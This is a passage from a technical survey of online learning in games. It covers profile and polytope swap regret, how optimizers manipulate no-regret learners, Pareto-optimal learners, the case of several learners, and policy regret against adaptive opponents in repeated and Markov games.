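Linear swap regret is at most profile swap regret, which is at most polytope swap regret, which is at most normal-form swap regret. For each consecutive pair, the smaller measure can be zero while the larger grows in proportion to T. In an ordinary game with one type and one stage, all four are equal.

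| Measure | Does keeping it low prevent manipulation? | Cost of keeping it low |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Not always, but a learner that fails to is manipulable | Efficient algorithms exist |
| Profile | Yes, and it is the exact condition if the learner sees the optimizer's moves | Efficient algorithms exist |
| Polytope | Yes, and it is the exact condition if the learner sees only its own payoffs | Known method grows with the number of plans |
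| Normal-form | Yes | Grows with the number of plans, or needs exponentially many rounds |

Low linear swap regret would stop the optimizer in the example with X and Y, because an affine map can make the first type copy the second. But it doesn't protect the learner in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* used a computer search to find a game with only two types and two actions in which an optimizer manipulates a learner with low linear swap regret. The paper conjectured that no efficient algorithm can keep polytope swap regret low.

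The condition a learner must meet depends on what it can observe. If it sees only the payoff each of its actions would have given, those payoffs could come from many different games, including some in which the optimizer has more moves, so it must meet the stricter polytope condition. A bidder that sees the auction's rules and the other bids needs to meet only the profile condition.

### Profile swap regret

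Let x_t be the learner's behaviour in round t and y_t the optimizer's. The record of the game is the average

φ = (1/T) Σ_t x_t ⊗ y_t,

where x ⊗ y is the table of products of each entry of x with each entry of y. In an ordinary game, φ gives the frequency of each pair of actions. In every game of this kind, it contains enough information to calculate both players' average payoffs.

Now write φ as a weighted average of products x_k ⊗ y_k, with weights λ_k that add up to 1. These pairs need not be ones that the players actually used. Let Reg(x, y) be the amount by which x falls short of the best response to y. Profile swap regret is

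T × min Σ_k λ_k·Reg(x_k, y_k),

where the minimum is over all ways of splitting φ. It is zero if the same record could have come from a game in which the learner best-responded in every round.

In that case the optimizer can't have earned more than its Stackelberg value V. Its average payoff depends only on φ, so it equals a weighted average of payoffs against best responses, none of which exceeds V. Conversely, suppose an optimizer can keep φ outside the set of records with zero profile swap regret. This set is convex, so some linear function is larger at φ than anywhere in the set. If that function gives the optimizer's payoffs, the optimizer earns more than V.

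Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps this regret to the order of √T. The results are compatible because a learner can steer φ towards the set without computing the distance between them. The hardness result matters more to an outside auditor who wants to check a record.

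### The 2026 algorithm

The 2025 algorithm is slow in practice because it builds on a method that, in every round, runs the ellipsoid algorithm, a general-purpose optimization routine that needs a lot of computation. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) replaces that method with a simpler one adapted from a 2015 algorithm by Bernstein and Shimkin.

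The learner keeps a running total U of the differences between its actual record and a reference record in which it always best-responds. In each round, it solves a zero-sum game whose payoffs come from U, which gives it a behaviour to play and a hypothetical move for the optimizer. It plays the behaviour and adds to the reference record the outcome of best-responding to the hypothetical move. It updates U when it sees the optimizer's real move.

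The minimax theorem ensures that each new difference is at a right angle to U or points back against it. By the Pythagorean theorem, T such steps of length at most L end at most L√T from the start. A hundred steps of length 1, for example, end at most 10 away. The distance per round between the actual record and the reference record is therefore at most L/√T. *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability*, a 2026 tutorial chapter, gives the bound as 2B/√T, where B limits the size of a single round's record.

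This distance doesn't depend on the scale of the learner's payoffs, so it also helps in Hartline's game, where protection comes slowly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that the optimizer's gain is at most this distance times a factor that depends only on the size of the game. The factor is 2 when each player has two actions. If the learner tracks the optimizer's moves in this way, the optimizer gains less than 0.06 per round over 10,000 rounds, whatever ε is. Against Hedge, it gained 0.40 when ε was 0.01. The learner must know its own payoffs to work out its best responses.

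The same algorithm also keeps linear swap regret low. When behaviour has d dimensions, Anagnostides and colleagues prove a bound of order d√T over T rounds, compared with at least d⁴√T for the previous efficient algorithm, published in 2025. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 in ten dimensions takes ten thousand rounds instead of ten billion. They also prove that for some sets of behaviours, no algorithm can beat order d√T once T is large enough.

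To reach this rate, the learner first has to rescale its set of behaviours so that the largest ellipsoid that fits inside becomes a ball. The learner does this once, before play begins, but the rescaling may take a lot of computation. The paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same rate without it. The bound on the distance between the two records holds without the rescaling, but its constant then depends on the shape of the sets.

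## What the defence costs, and where several learners remain exposed

Low swap regret stops an optimizer from gaining by changing its play, but a learner with this protection may earn less than one that can be manipulated. In the modified auction example, a buyer that prevented manipulation would face the seller's best posted price and earn less than a buyer the seller manipulated with a falling reserve price.

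### Menus

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learners by their menus. A record of play gives the long-run frequency of each pair of actions, and a learner's menu is the set of all records that an optimizer can bring about against it, including mixtures of them. The designer sets the menu by choosing a learning rule, and the optimizer picks the record it prefers.

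If the learner in Conitzer's game always plays Left, its menu contains only records with Left in every round. The optimizer picks the one with Up in every round, and both earn 1. If the learner instead has low swap regret, its menu contains every record in which it best-responds. The optimizer then picks the record with Right in every round and equal shares of Up and Down, and earns 2.5 while the learner earns 0.5.

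An optimizer can play the same mixed strategy in every round, so for each of the optimizer's mixed strategies, a menu must contain a record that pairs it with some mixed strategy of the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every closed convex set of records with this property is the menu of some algorithm. A designer can also enlarge any menu by having the learner follow an agreed schedule of moves, as in the construction by Brown and colleagues described earlier.

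In games where the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, the smallest of any no-regret learner. Choosing between the Blum–Mansour construction and its newer rivals therefore affects how fast the learner learns and how much computation it needs, but not what an optimizer can achieve in the long run.

### Pareto-optimal learners

A designer often knows the learner's payoffs but not the optimizer's. One learner Pareto-dominates another if, in the long run, it earns at least as much per round for every possible set of optimizer payoffs, and more for at least one. A learner is Pareto-optimal if no other learner dominates it.

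Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every learner with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal. They also give an exact test for other no-regret learners whose menus are polytopes. Such a learner is Pareto-optimal if and only if it has no swap regret in any record where it earns only its zero-sum value, which is what it would get from an optimizer that cared only about hurting it.

To see why, suppose a menu has a corner at which the learner earns its zero-sum value and has swap regret. The designer can remove this corner, because it lies outside the low-swap-regret menu that every no-regret menu must contain. An optimizer that would have chosen the corner must now choose something else. The learner does at least as well as before, because every record on a no-regret menu gives it at least its zero-sum value, and against some optimizers it does better.

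Hedge fails this test in a game from research on contracts. We can read the learner's actions as levels of effort and the optimizer's as paying or not paying. The table gives the learner's payoffs.

| | No effort | Basic effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer pays | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Employer doesn't pay | 0 | −1/6 | −1/2 |

Suppose the employer pays for 400 rounds and then stops for 800, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The learner chooses high effort until round 600, when the totals for high and basic effort are both 100. It then switches to basic effort and loses 1/6 per round, so the learner's own total falls from 100 to 0 by round 1,200. An employer that never paid could also have held the learner to 0. The learner has swap regret because it would have kept 100 by making no effort after round 600.

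Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in this game, and in games with slightly different payoffs, some other learner dominates every FTRL learner, including Hedge. Most of the proof shows that the menu is a polytope, and they conjecture that the test also works for menus that are not. If so, Hedge is also dominated in the earlier three-action game, because the half-and-half plan leaves the learner with a total of 0, which is its zero-sum value, and a swap regret of 450.

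The learner that dominates Hedge often does not have low swap regret. Replacing Hedge with the Blum–Mansour construction may therefore lower the learner's payoff against some optimizers, as in the auction example. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal menus. A designer can start with the low-swap-regret menu and add any records that leave the learner without external regret and give it more than its zero-sum value. This helps a designer who has a guess about the optimizer's payoffs but wants protection if it is wrong.

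Pareto-optimality by itself is a weak guarantee. If Up and Left gave the learner a payoff of slightly more than 1 in Conitzer's game, always playing Left would be Pareto-optimal. A learner that did this would do well against Conitzer's optimizer but get nothing against one that prefers Down.

### When both players learn

Brown and colleagues ask whether two players would both choose low-swap-regret algorithms if they had to announce their algorithms before a long game. If both do, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by swapping any of its actions for another. A player that instead switches to its best fixed strategy gets its Stackelberg value, the most anyone can earn against a low-swap-regret opponent. Both players would therefore keep their algorithms only if the correlated equilibrium already gives each its Stackelberg value.

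In Conitzer's game, two such learners would settle on Up and Left, but the optimizer would earn more by committing to a mixed strategy instead of learning.

Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player gains by switching. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player plays a single action that is a best response to the other's. Having such an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that both players will stay, since Conitzer's game has one and a player still gains by switching. Zero-sum games are an exception because each player's Stackelberg value equals the value of the game. For any game without weakly dominated actions, whether either player would switch can be computed in polynomial time.

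A player must know the game to commit to the best fixed strategy, but can sometimes gain without that knowledge. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player facing a low-swap-regret opponent can switch to an algorithm with only low external regret. In the long run, the switch may raise the player's payoff and never lowers it.

### Simulated contests between learners

In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024) simulated contests between Hedge and a Blum–Mansour learner built from copies of Hedge. Each contest lasted 1,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. In the auctions, both bidders valued the item at 1 and chose bids in steps of 0.05. In Battle of the Sexes, the players earn 1 and 0.1 if both choose A, 0.1 and 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better for each player, but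 both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table gives a player's average payoff per round when both algorithms use a learning rate of 0.5.

| Game | Opponent | Payoff using Hedge | Payoff using Blum–Mansour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Hedge | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second-price auction | Blum–Mansour | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Hedge | 0.49 | 0.36 |
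| Battle of the Sexes | Blum–Mansour | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| First-price auction | Hedge | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| First-price auction | Blum–Mansour | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Either | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The researchers conclude that the stronger guarantee usually lowers a player's payoff. Their results support this in the second-price auction and Battle of the Sexes, but in the first-price auction the Blum–Mansour learner earned more against both opponents. Chance also affects the results in Battle of the Sexes. When two Hedge learners played each other, one averaged 0.49 and the other 0.58, although the game gives neither player an advantage.

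Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to learning speed. The Blum–Mansour learner splits each round's payoffs among k copies of Hedge, so at first it adapts roughly k times more slowly than Hedge alone. In the second-price auction, Hedge learns sooner to bid its full value, after which its rival can't win at a profit. In Battle of the Sexes, Hedge settles sooner on the outcome it prefers, and the slower learner adapts to that choice.

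Zrnic and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the slower side leads. Xu and colleagues explain that both of their learners start by playing at random, so the faster one takes up a definite position first. A slow learner that started with its preferred action wouldn't have this disadvantage.

Battle of the Sexes provides good evidence that speed matters. With two actions, Hedge also has low swap regret, so a difference in guarantees can't explain the gap. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers raised the Blum–Mansour learner's rate to 0.75 to compensate for its slowness. Over 1,000 simulations, the two algorithms earned 0.54 and 0.55 against Hedge.

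In the auctions, the same correction set the learning rate to 0.1 for Hedge and 0.88 for Blum–Mansour. This appears to have overcompensated, because Hedge then learned more slowly than Blum–Mansour. In the second-price auction, a player facing Hedge earned 0.16 by using Blum–Mansour and 0.08 by using Hedge.

Xu and colleagues also searched random games for differences that remained after the correction. They found none larger than 0.1 per round in games with two to five actions per player. Against a Hedge opponent, Blum–Mansour earned about 0.1 more than Hedge did in a few games with seven actions, and about 0.1 less in others. They couldn't tell whether the algorithms had reached different equilibria or whether the correction suited some payoff tables better than others.

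These simulations used particular games and learning rates, and none of the opponents planned ahead. The swap-regret guarantee covers every game and opponent, but in the auctions it is weak after only 1,000 rounds. With 20 bids, the bound from the previous section is about 0.49 per round, nearly half the payoff range. A designer who expects a short game against ordinary learning opponents should therefore worry more about the learning rate than about swap regret. The guarantee matters more in a long game against an opponent that plans ahead.

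### Two learners facing one optimizer

When an optimizer faces several learners at once, low swap regret for each learner doesn't prevent manipulation. Collina and colleagues prove this with a game in which an optimizer and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners differ. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour construction with the same learning rate and randomize independently.

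If the optimizer always plays 0, both learners soon do the same and it earns almost nothing. It does better by tossing a fair coin each round. The counts of 0s and 1s drift apart by chance, typically by about 100 after 10,000 rounds. Both learners see the same tosses and lean towards the same number, so they differ in fewer than half the rounds. With the paper's learning rate of 1/√T, the optimizer earns about 0.484 per round.

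The optimizer can avoid this drift by alternating between 0 and 1. The counts then never differ by more than one, so the learners stay close to even odds and choose differently in almost exactly half of the rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the optimizer gains about 150 more than it would by tossing a coin. Collina and colleagues prove a far smaller gap, about 0.00001 per round, but it applies to every fixed mix and doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

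The learners lose almost nothing, since each matches the optimizer about half the time under either plan. Their low swap regret still means that neither could have gained much by swapping one action for another. But it doesn't control how often the two learners choose the same action, and the optimizer's payoff depends only on that. With a single learner, an optimizer could break a near-tie between the learner's actions by shifting its own mix slightly, but here any shift pushes both learners toward the same action.

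Collina and colleagues give another reason for learners to prevent manipulation, even when being manipulated doesn't directly harm them. Their example is a group of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows much more than they do. If the owner can't gain by changing its play, the sellers face a simpler and more predictable opponent.

### Joint protection and its cost

Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that give each learner low swap regret and together prevent manipulation. Like the 2026 algorithm for a single learner, they keep a running total U of the differences between the actual record and a reference record. In each round:

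1. The learners consider a game in which they have their real payoffs and an imaginary optimizer has payoffs given by U.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a set of mixed strategies that are all best responses to one another.
3. Each learner plays its own part of the equilibrium, and the reference record adds the outcome of the whole equilibrium.
4. The learners see the optimizer's real move and update U.

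The imaginary optimizer best-responds, so the real optimizer's move can't score higher against U. As before, this keeps U from growing quickly, and the distance per round between the two records is at most sqrt(2/T), or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. In every round of the reference record, the learners are in equilibrium with each other given the optimizer's strategy. Another modification lets an optimizer reach each such outcome with a fixed strategy, so it has no lasting reason to vary its play.

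The learners need to agree before the game on how to choose among equilibria. They also need to know one another's payoffs, which competing sellers may be unable or unwilling to share. Once the game starts, they don't need to communicate, because each can do the same calculation from the optimizer's public moves.

The calculation may also be impractical. No known algorithm finds Nash equilibria in polynomial time for every game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Collina and colleagues prove that joint protection can't avoid this difficulty in general, even if the learners need only low external regret.

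The proof takes any two-player game and adds an optimizer that can bet on what a learner would gain by switching to a given action. Suppose two learners play matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The learner who wants a match tosses a fair coin, while the other shows heads with probability 0.6. The first learner could raise its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 by always showing heads, so an optimizer that bets on this switch earns 0.1 on average.

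The optimizer sees the learners' current probabilities and can place the best bet in every round. Its average payoff stays near 0 only if the learners are close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. Anyone could then find an approximate equilibrium by simulating the learners against this optimizer and picking a round at random. If the learners were fast and needed only a polynomial number of rounds, this method would also be fast, but most researchers believe no fast method exists. Like the hardness results for optimizers, the theorem concerns games in general. Small games are often easy to solve, and the auction defences described earlier avoid the problem by using the structure of auctions.

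Learners that share a secret source of random numbers can also avoid the problem. They can act as a single player whose actions are combinations of their individual actions, and use the single-learner methods. In the matching game, they could follow a shared coin toss in each round and never differ, which would hold the optimizer to 0 without reducing their own payoffs. Learners that draw independently can't do this, because they will sometimes differ unless they follow a predictable schedule. Collina and colleagues point out that competing sellers may not trust each other enough to share randomness, and that regulators restrict the information they can exchange.

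Joint protection also depends on every learner following the protocol. In a modified version, each learner compares its payoffs with what it would expect if the others complied, and switches permanently to a bandit version of Blum–Mansour if the difference is too large. Switching keeps the learner's own swap regret low but gives up the joint protection. To make the comparison, the learner has to play at random with probability T^(−1/4), which is a tenth of the time in a game of 10,000 rounds.

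### When several learners leave the optimizer worse off

Facing several learners can also hurt the optimizer. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that the optimizer is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value when it faces two no-regret learners instead of one. With several learners, the Stackelberg value is defined by assuming that they respond to the optimizer's strategy with a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

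In D'Andrea's example, one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. Both learners earn 1 if they play Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. The optimizer has only one action, so it can't influence them. The table shows the optimizer's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 0 |

Every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the optimizer 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0 even if the learners play the equilibrium that is worst for it. But the learners can cycle through (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left). Each learner then averages 2/3 per round and has no swap regret, while the optimizer averages −1/3. D'Andrea constructs algorithms with tie-breaking rules chosen to produce this cycle, so the example shows only that such an outcome is possible.

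D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for the optimizer. If every learner has low swap regret, a fixed strategy guarantees the optimizer nearly what it would earn if the learners responded with the correlated equilibrium worst for it. In this example, that equilibrium is the cycle, and the guarantee is exactly −1/3.

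## Opponents that react to what the learner does

External regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so a learner that minimizes it can miss most of the payoff available against an opponent that reacts, even one that isn't trying to exploit the learner.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

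| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Defecting earns a player at least 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so each time a learner cooperates, its regret relative to always defecting rises by at least 0.2. Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 167, so it cooperates at most about 830 times on average. Two no-regret learners end up defecting in nearly every round and earn 0.2 each.

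Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and earn 0.6 each per round. Yet each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting would have paid 1 if the other player had kept cooperating, even though a tit-for-tat player would have retaliated.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that includes the opponent's reaction. Write u_t(a_1, …, a_t) for the learner's payoff in round t after it has played the actions a_1 to a_t. Policy regret is

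max_a Σ_t u_t(a, …, a) − E[Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_t)].

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing a from the start, with the opponent reacting to that. External regret instead uses u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a), the payoff from playing a in round t when the opponent has reacted to the learner's actual earlier moves. The table compares the two measures over 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat.

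| Learner's behaviour | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 2,001 | 0 | 3,999 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Hedge soon behaves like the learner in the second row of the table. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner can reduce its external regret either by collecting more reward or by making the alternatives look worse. If an opponent responds to one particular action by making every action worthless in the next round, a learner that keeps playing that action has almost no external regret and collects almost no reward.

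Policy regret equals ordinary regret when the opponent fixes its moves in advance, so a learner with low policy regret can still be manipulated. In the earlier three-action game, for example, the optimizer's half-and-half plan doesn't depend on the learner's moves, so the learner has neither kind of regret even though the optimizer exploits it. Policy regret also doesn't count what a learner loses by sticking to one action when payoffs change for reasons unrelated to its play.

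### Opponents that never forget

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that picks an action the learner has a positive probability of playing in the first round. If the learner plays that action in the first round, every later payoff is 0 for all actions. Otherwise, every later payoff is 1.

A learner that starts by tossing a fair coin between two actions expects to lose about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Always playing the better action would have lost nothing. The learner's external regret is zero however the coin lands, because after the first round its current action doesn't affect its payoff.

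A grudging opponent creates the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates until the learner defects once, then defects forever. A learner that defects even once can earn no more than 0.2 in any round after the opponent starts retaliating. But a learner that never defects can't find out whether its opponent would have cooperated unconditionally, in which case it could have earned 1 per round by defecting.

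An opponent can also target a particular algorithm. In another example from the paper, the opponent simulates EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability with which EXP3 would play it. EXP3's probabilities become nearly equal, so with ten actions it loses about 0.1 per round. Always playing the same action would have lost much less, because the simulated EXP3 would have lowered that action's probability, and therefore its loss.

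### Playing in blocks

Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain a positive result by limiting the opponent's memory. An opponent has memory m if the learner's payoff depends only on its current action and its previous m actions. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, and so does an opponent that imposes a fixed penalty whenever the learner changes actions.

The learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses an action at the start of each block, and the learner plays it for the whole block. The algorithm then receives the block's average payoff as if it were the payoff from a single round.

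Suppose the blocks last 74 rounds and the opponent plays tit-for-tat. If the learner cooperates after a block of defection, it earns 0 in the first round and 0.6 in each of the other 73, an average of 0.59. If it defects after a block of cooperation, it earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the others, an average of 0.21. The average payoff now mostly reflects how the opponent responds to the action played in that block, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

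If the original algorithm's regret after J decisions is at most R(J), the policy regret of the block version is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer blocks raise the first term because the algorithm makes fewer decisions. They lower the second term, which covers the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block's action. The last term covers an incomplete final block.

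For EXP3 with two actions, a million rounds and a memory of 1, the bound is lowest with blocks of about 74 rounds, at about 40,400 in total or 0.040 per round. Against tit-for-tat, this guarantees an average of at least 0.559. Over 10,000 rounds, the best block length is about 16 and the guaranteed average is only about 0.41. The learner doesn't need to know m, but a learner that does know it can ignore the first m rounds of each block and choose a better block length. In one of the paper's applications, the bound then grows as m^(1/3) instead of m + 1.

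EXP3's policy-regret bound grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for its external regret, so halving the bound on average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate in general, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018). The same block method works for swap regret, where the comparison again accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the swapped actions.

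### When the two measures conflict

Sometimes no sequence of play can keep both policy regret and external regret low. Arora and colleagues prove this in their 2018 paper, using payoffs that depend on the learner's current action and its previous two. In the simplest version, if the learner played A in both of the previous rounds, the current round pays 1/2 for A and 1 for B. Otherwise, it pays nothing.

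A learner that always plays A earns 1/2 per round. It has no policy regret, but its external regret is 1/2 per round because B would have earned 1 each round. If the learner instead repeats the cycle A, A, B, it collects every payoff that becomes available and has no external regret. But it earns only 1/3 per round, so its policy regret is 1/6 per round.

No other sequence avoids this conflict. After each B, the learner must play A twice before another payoff becomes available, so it can approach an average of 1/2 only by playing B rarely. But to have low external regret, it must play B nearly every time a payoff is available, which limits its average to 1/3.

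Arora and colleagues argue that an opponent pursuing its own payoff is unlikely to behave this way. They prove that the conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning ones whose probabilities barely change when a few recent moves change. Hedge and EXP3 are stable. With the learning rate of 0.0083 used earlier for two actions and 10,000 rounds, changing one past move shifts Hedge's probabilities by at most about 0.004. The opponent's reaction therefore makes little difference to the comparison, and the learner's policy regret exceeds its external regret by at most the order of m√T.

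This result uses a weaker definition of policy regret, which changes only the learner's last m moves. An opponent running Hedge responds to the whole history, so the definition leaves out most of its reaction. In the Battle of the Sexes described earlier, suppose two Hedge learners settle on A, which pays the second player only 0.1. That player has almost no regret under this definition, because a few rounds of B would hardly affect the other learner. If the second player had played B from the start, though, the other learner would eventually have switched to B, and the second player would have earned nearly 1 per round.

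If both players have low external regret, play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by switching to a single action while the other carried on as before. According to the paper, if both have low policy regret, play approaches a policy equilibrium, which requires only that such a switch be unprofitable once the other player has reacted. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria, such as cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, are not coarse correlated equilibria.

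### Repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues propose a broader measure, repeated policy regret. It compares the learner's expected total with what the best alternative strategy would have earned if the opponents had kept their rules for responding to history, so their moves may differ from those in the actual game. The alternative may react to the opponents and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players each have a repeated policy regret of at most 0.4 over the whole game, because the only profitable change is to defect in the last round.

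The measure needs limits on the alternative strategy, or no learner could keep its regret low. Liu and colleagues show this with a game in which the learner guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show. The opponent can always show the side the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average. An alternative that could change freely from round to round would guess every coin correctly. Requiring it to follow one fixed rule isn't enough, because a rule with perfect memory can count the rounds and set a separate guess for each.

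The opponents' memories must also be limited. In the paper's example, the opponent's first move determines whether its second move will copy the learner's first move or be the opposite, and the opponent chooses whichever makes defection more likely. It then repeats its second move forever. The learner could have secured cooperation for the rest of the game with the right first move. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at least 0.125 per round on average.

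The opponent needs to remember only the previous round, because its own last move preserves the information. The block method doesn't cover this case, since it requires the payoffs to depend only on the learner's recent actions.

Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of old events to fade. If two histories agree over the last L rounds, an opponent's probability of playing any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. This condition is strict enough to exclude tit-for-tat, because the factor is finite even when L = 0, while tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating changes from 1 to 0 when the learner defects.

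### Three ways to reduce it

Even with these limits, minimizing repeated policy regret is a non-convex problem, because changing the strategy in one round affects the histories that later strategies depend on. Liu and colleagues give three algorithms.

The first algorithm assumes that the learner has a subroutine for solving non-convex optimization problems. It achieves sublinear regret under only the restrictions on memory and on how fast the alternative strategy changes, but the subroutine may need an impractical amount of computation.

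The second minimizes a local version of the regret, which adds up the gains from changing the strategy in one round at a time. This makes the problem convex, so the learner can use gradient descent. For two players, the guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. Whatever the learner has done, the probability that an opponent cooperates can then vary by less than seven percentage points, for example between 47% and 53%.

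Tracking history also greatly increases the number of rounds needed for a useful guarantee. With two actions per player, the bound on average regret is of order 4^(m+1)·sqrt(P/T) + (5/8)^(m+1), where T is the number of rounds played, m is the number of past rounds the algorithm tracks, and P limits the total change in the alternative strategy. With P = 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only after roughly 10 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

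The third algorithm minimizes the original regret against opponents whose rules change slowly. It treats the last M rounds as the state of a larger game and chooses the long-run frequency of each combination of state and actions, which makes the problem convex. All players must have a memory of M rounds and play every action with some minimum probability. These conditions allow an opponent that plays tit-for-tat but makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, because the mistakes prevent it from preserving information indefinitely by repeating itself. The number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many rounds.

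The second and third algorithms use the opponents' past moves and their past strategies, which include how the opponents would have responded to histories that never occurred. A learner in a market would rarely have this information.

### Stag Hunt experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the local version in Stag Hunt, where players do best if both choose Stag but Hare is safer.

| | Other player chooses Stag | Other player chooses Hare |
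|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hare | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the other player will not react later, Stag is the better choice only when that player chooses it with probability above 2/3. Two memoryless gradient learners that start from uniformly random probabilities and take small steps therefore reach mutual Stag only about 22% of the time. Otherwise they reach mutual Hare, so their average final payoff is about 0.61.

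Liu and colleagues ran their algorithm 10,000 times from random starting strategies, with 100,000 steps per run, a step size of 0.01 and memories of one to three rounds. They report that the algorithm led players to mutual Stag more often. The experiment used one small game in which both players ran the same algorithm, so it is evidence about cooperation between such learners and doesn't test whether an optimizer could exploit them.

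### Games with states

In a Markov game, the players move between states, such as positions in a board game or the stock held by two competing shops. At each step, the current state and both players' actions determine their payoffs and the probability of moving to each possible next state. The players repeat the game in episodes of H steps, and a policy specifies what a player does in every state at each step.

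*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games. The opponent chooses its policy for each episode in response to the learner's current and past policies. As before, an opponent with unlimited memory can force policy regret proportional to the number of episodes T.

Limiting the opponent's memory helps less than it does in a game without states. If the opponent's policy can change arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with H, even if the opponent ignores the learner. If the opponent must use the same response rule throughout, the worst-case regret is still of order min(T, A^(HS)), where A is the number of learner actions and S the number of states. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, deterministic policies. The opponent's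 response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to another, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a consistency condition. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state and step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. In the example, a learner facing an opponent that responds only to the current policy has 100 responses to learn, one for each combination of state, step and action. For opponents with longer memories, the condition applies to sequences of policies.

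For this kind of opponent, one algorithm calculates the highest value each policy could plausibly have, given what the learner has seen of the game and the opponent, and plays the policy with the highest result. For opponents with longer memories, a second algorithm plays each policy for many episodes, ignores the first few while the opponent adjusts, and gradually eliminates inferior policies.

Both algorithms have policy regret of order √T, ignoring logarithms. The second algorithm's bound also grows as states become harder to reach. If the least accessible combination of state and action occurs once in 10,000 episodes under some policy, the bound's main term is 100 times larger than it would be if the combination always occurred. Both have to search all the policies, so they are impractical for large games.

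Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that self-interested opponents have reason to be consistent, but an opponent that plans ahead may not be. For example, a shop deciding whether to enter a market would consider how its rival will set prices afterwards. If the rival changes only those later prices, the shop may change its decision to enter, which breaks the consistency condition.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers players who see only signals about the state. Instead of strict consistency, it requires the opponent's response to vary smoothly with what the opponent would expect the learner to do at that point. This excludes an opponent that always plays an exact best response, because its choice can jump when the learner's policy changes slightly.

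The algorithm plays one policy at a time, for periods that can double in length up to a limit, and ends a period early if the data contradict its model of the game. If no period ended early, it would use only about 20 policies over a million episodes. For a fixed game, its policy regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T. Arora also extends the guarantee to opponents with unlimited memory if the influence of old policies fades geometrically.

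### Extortion

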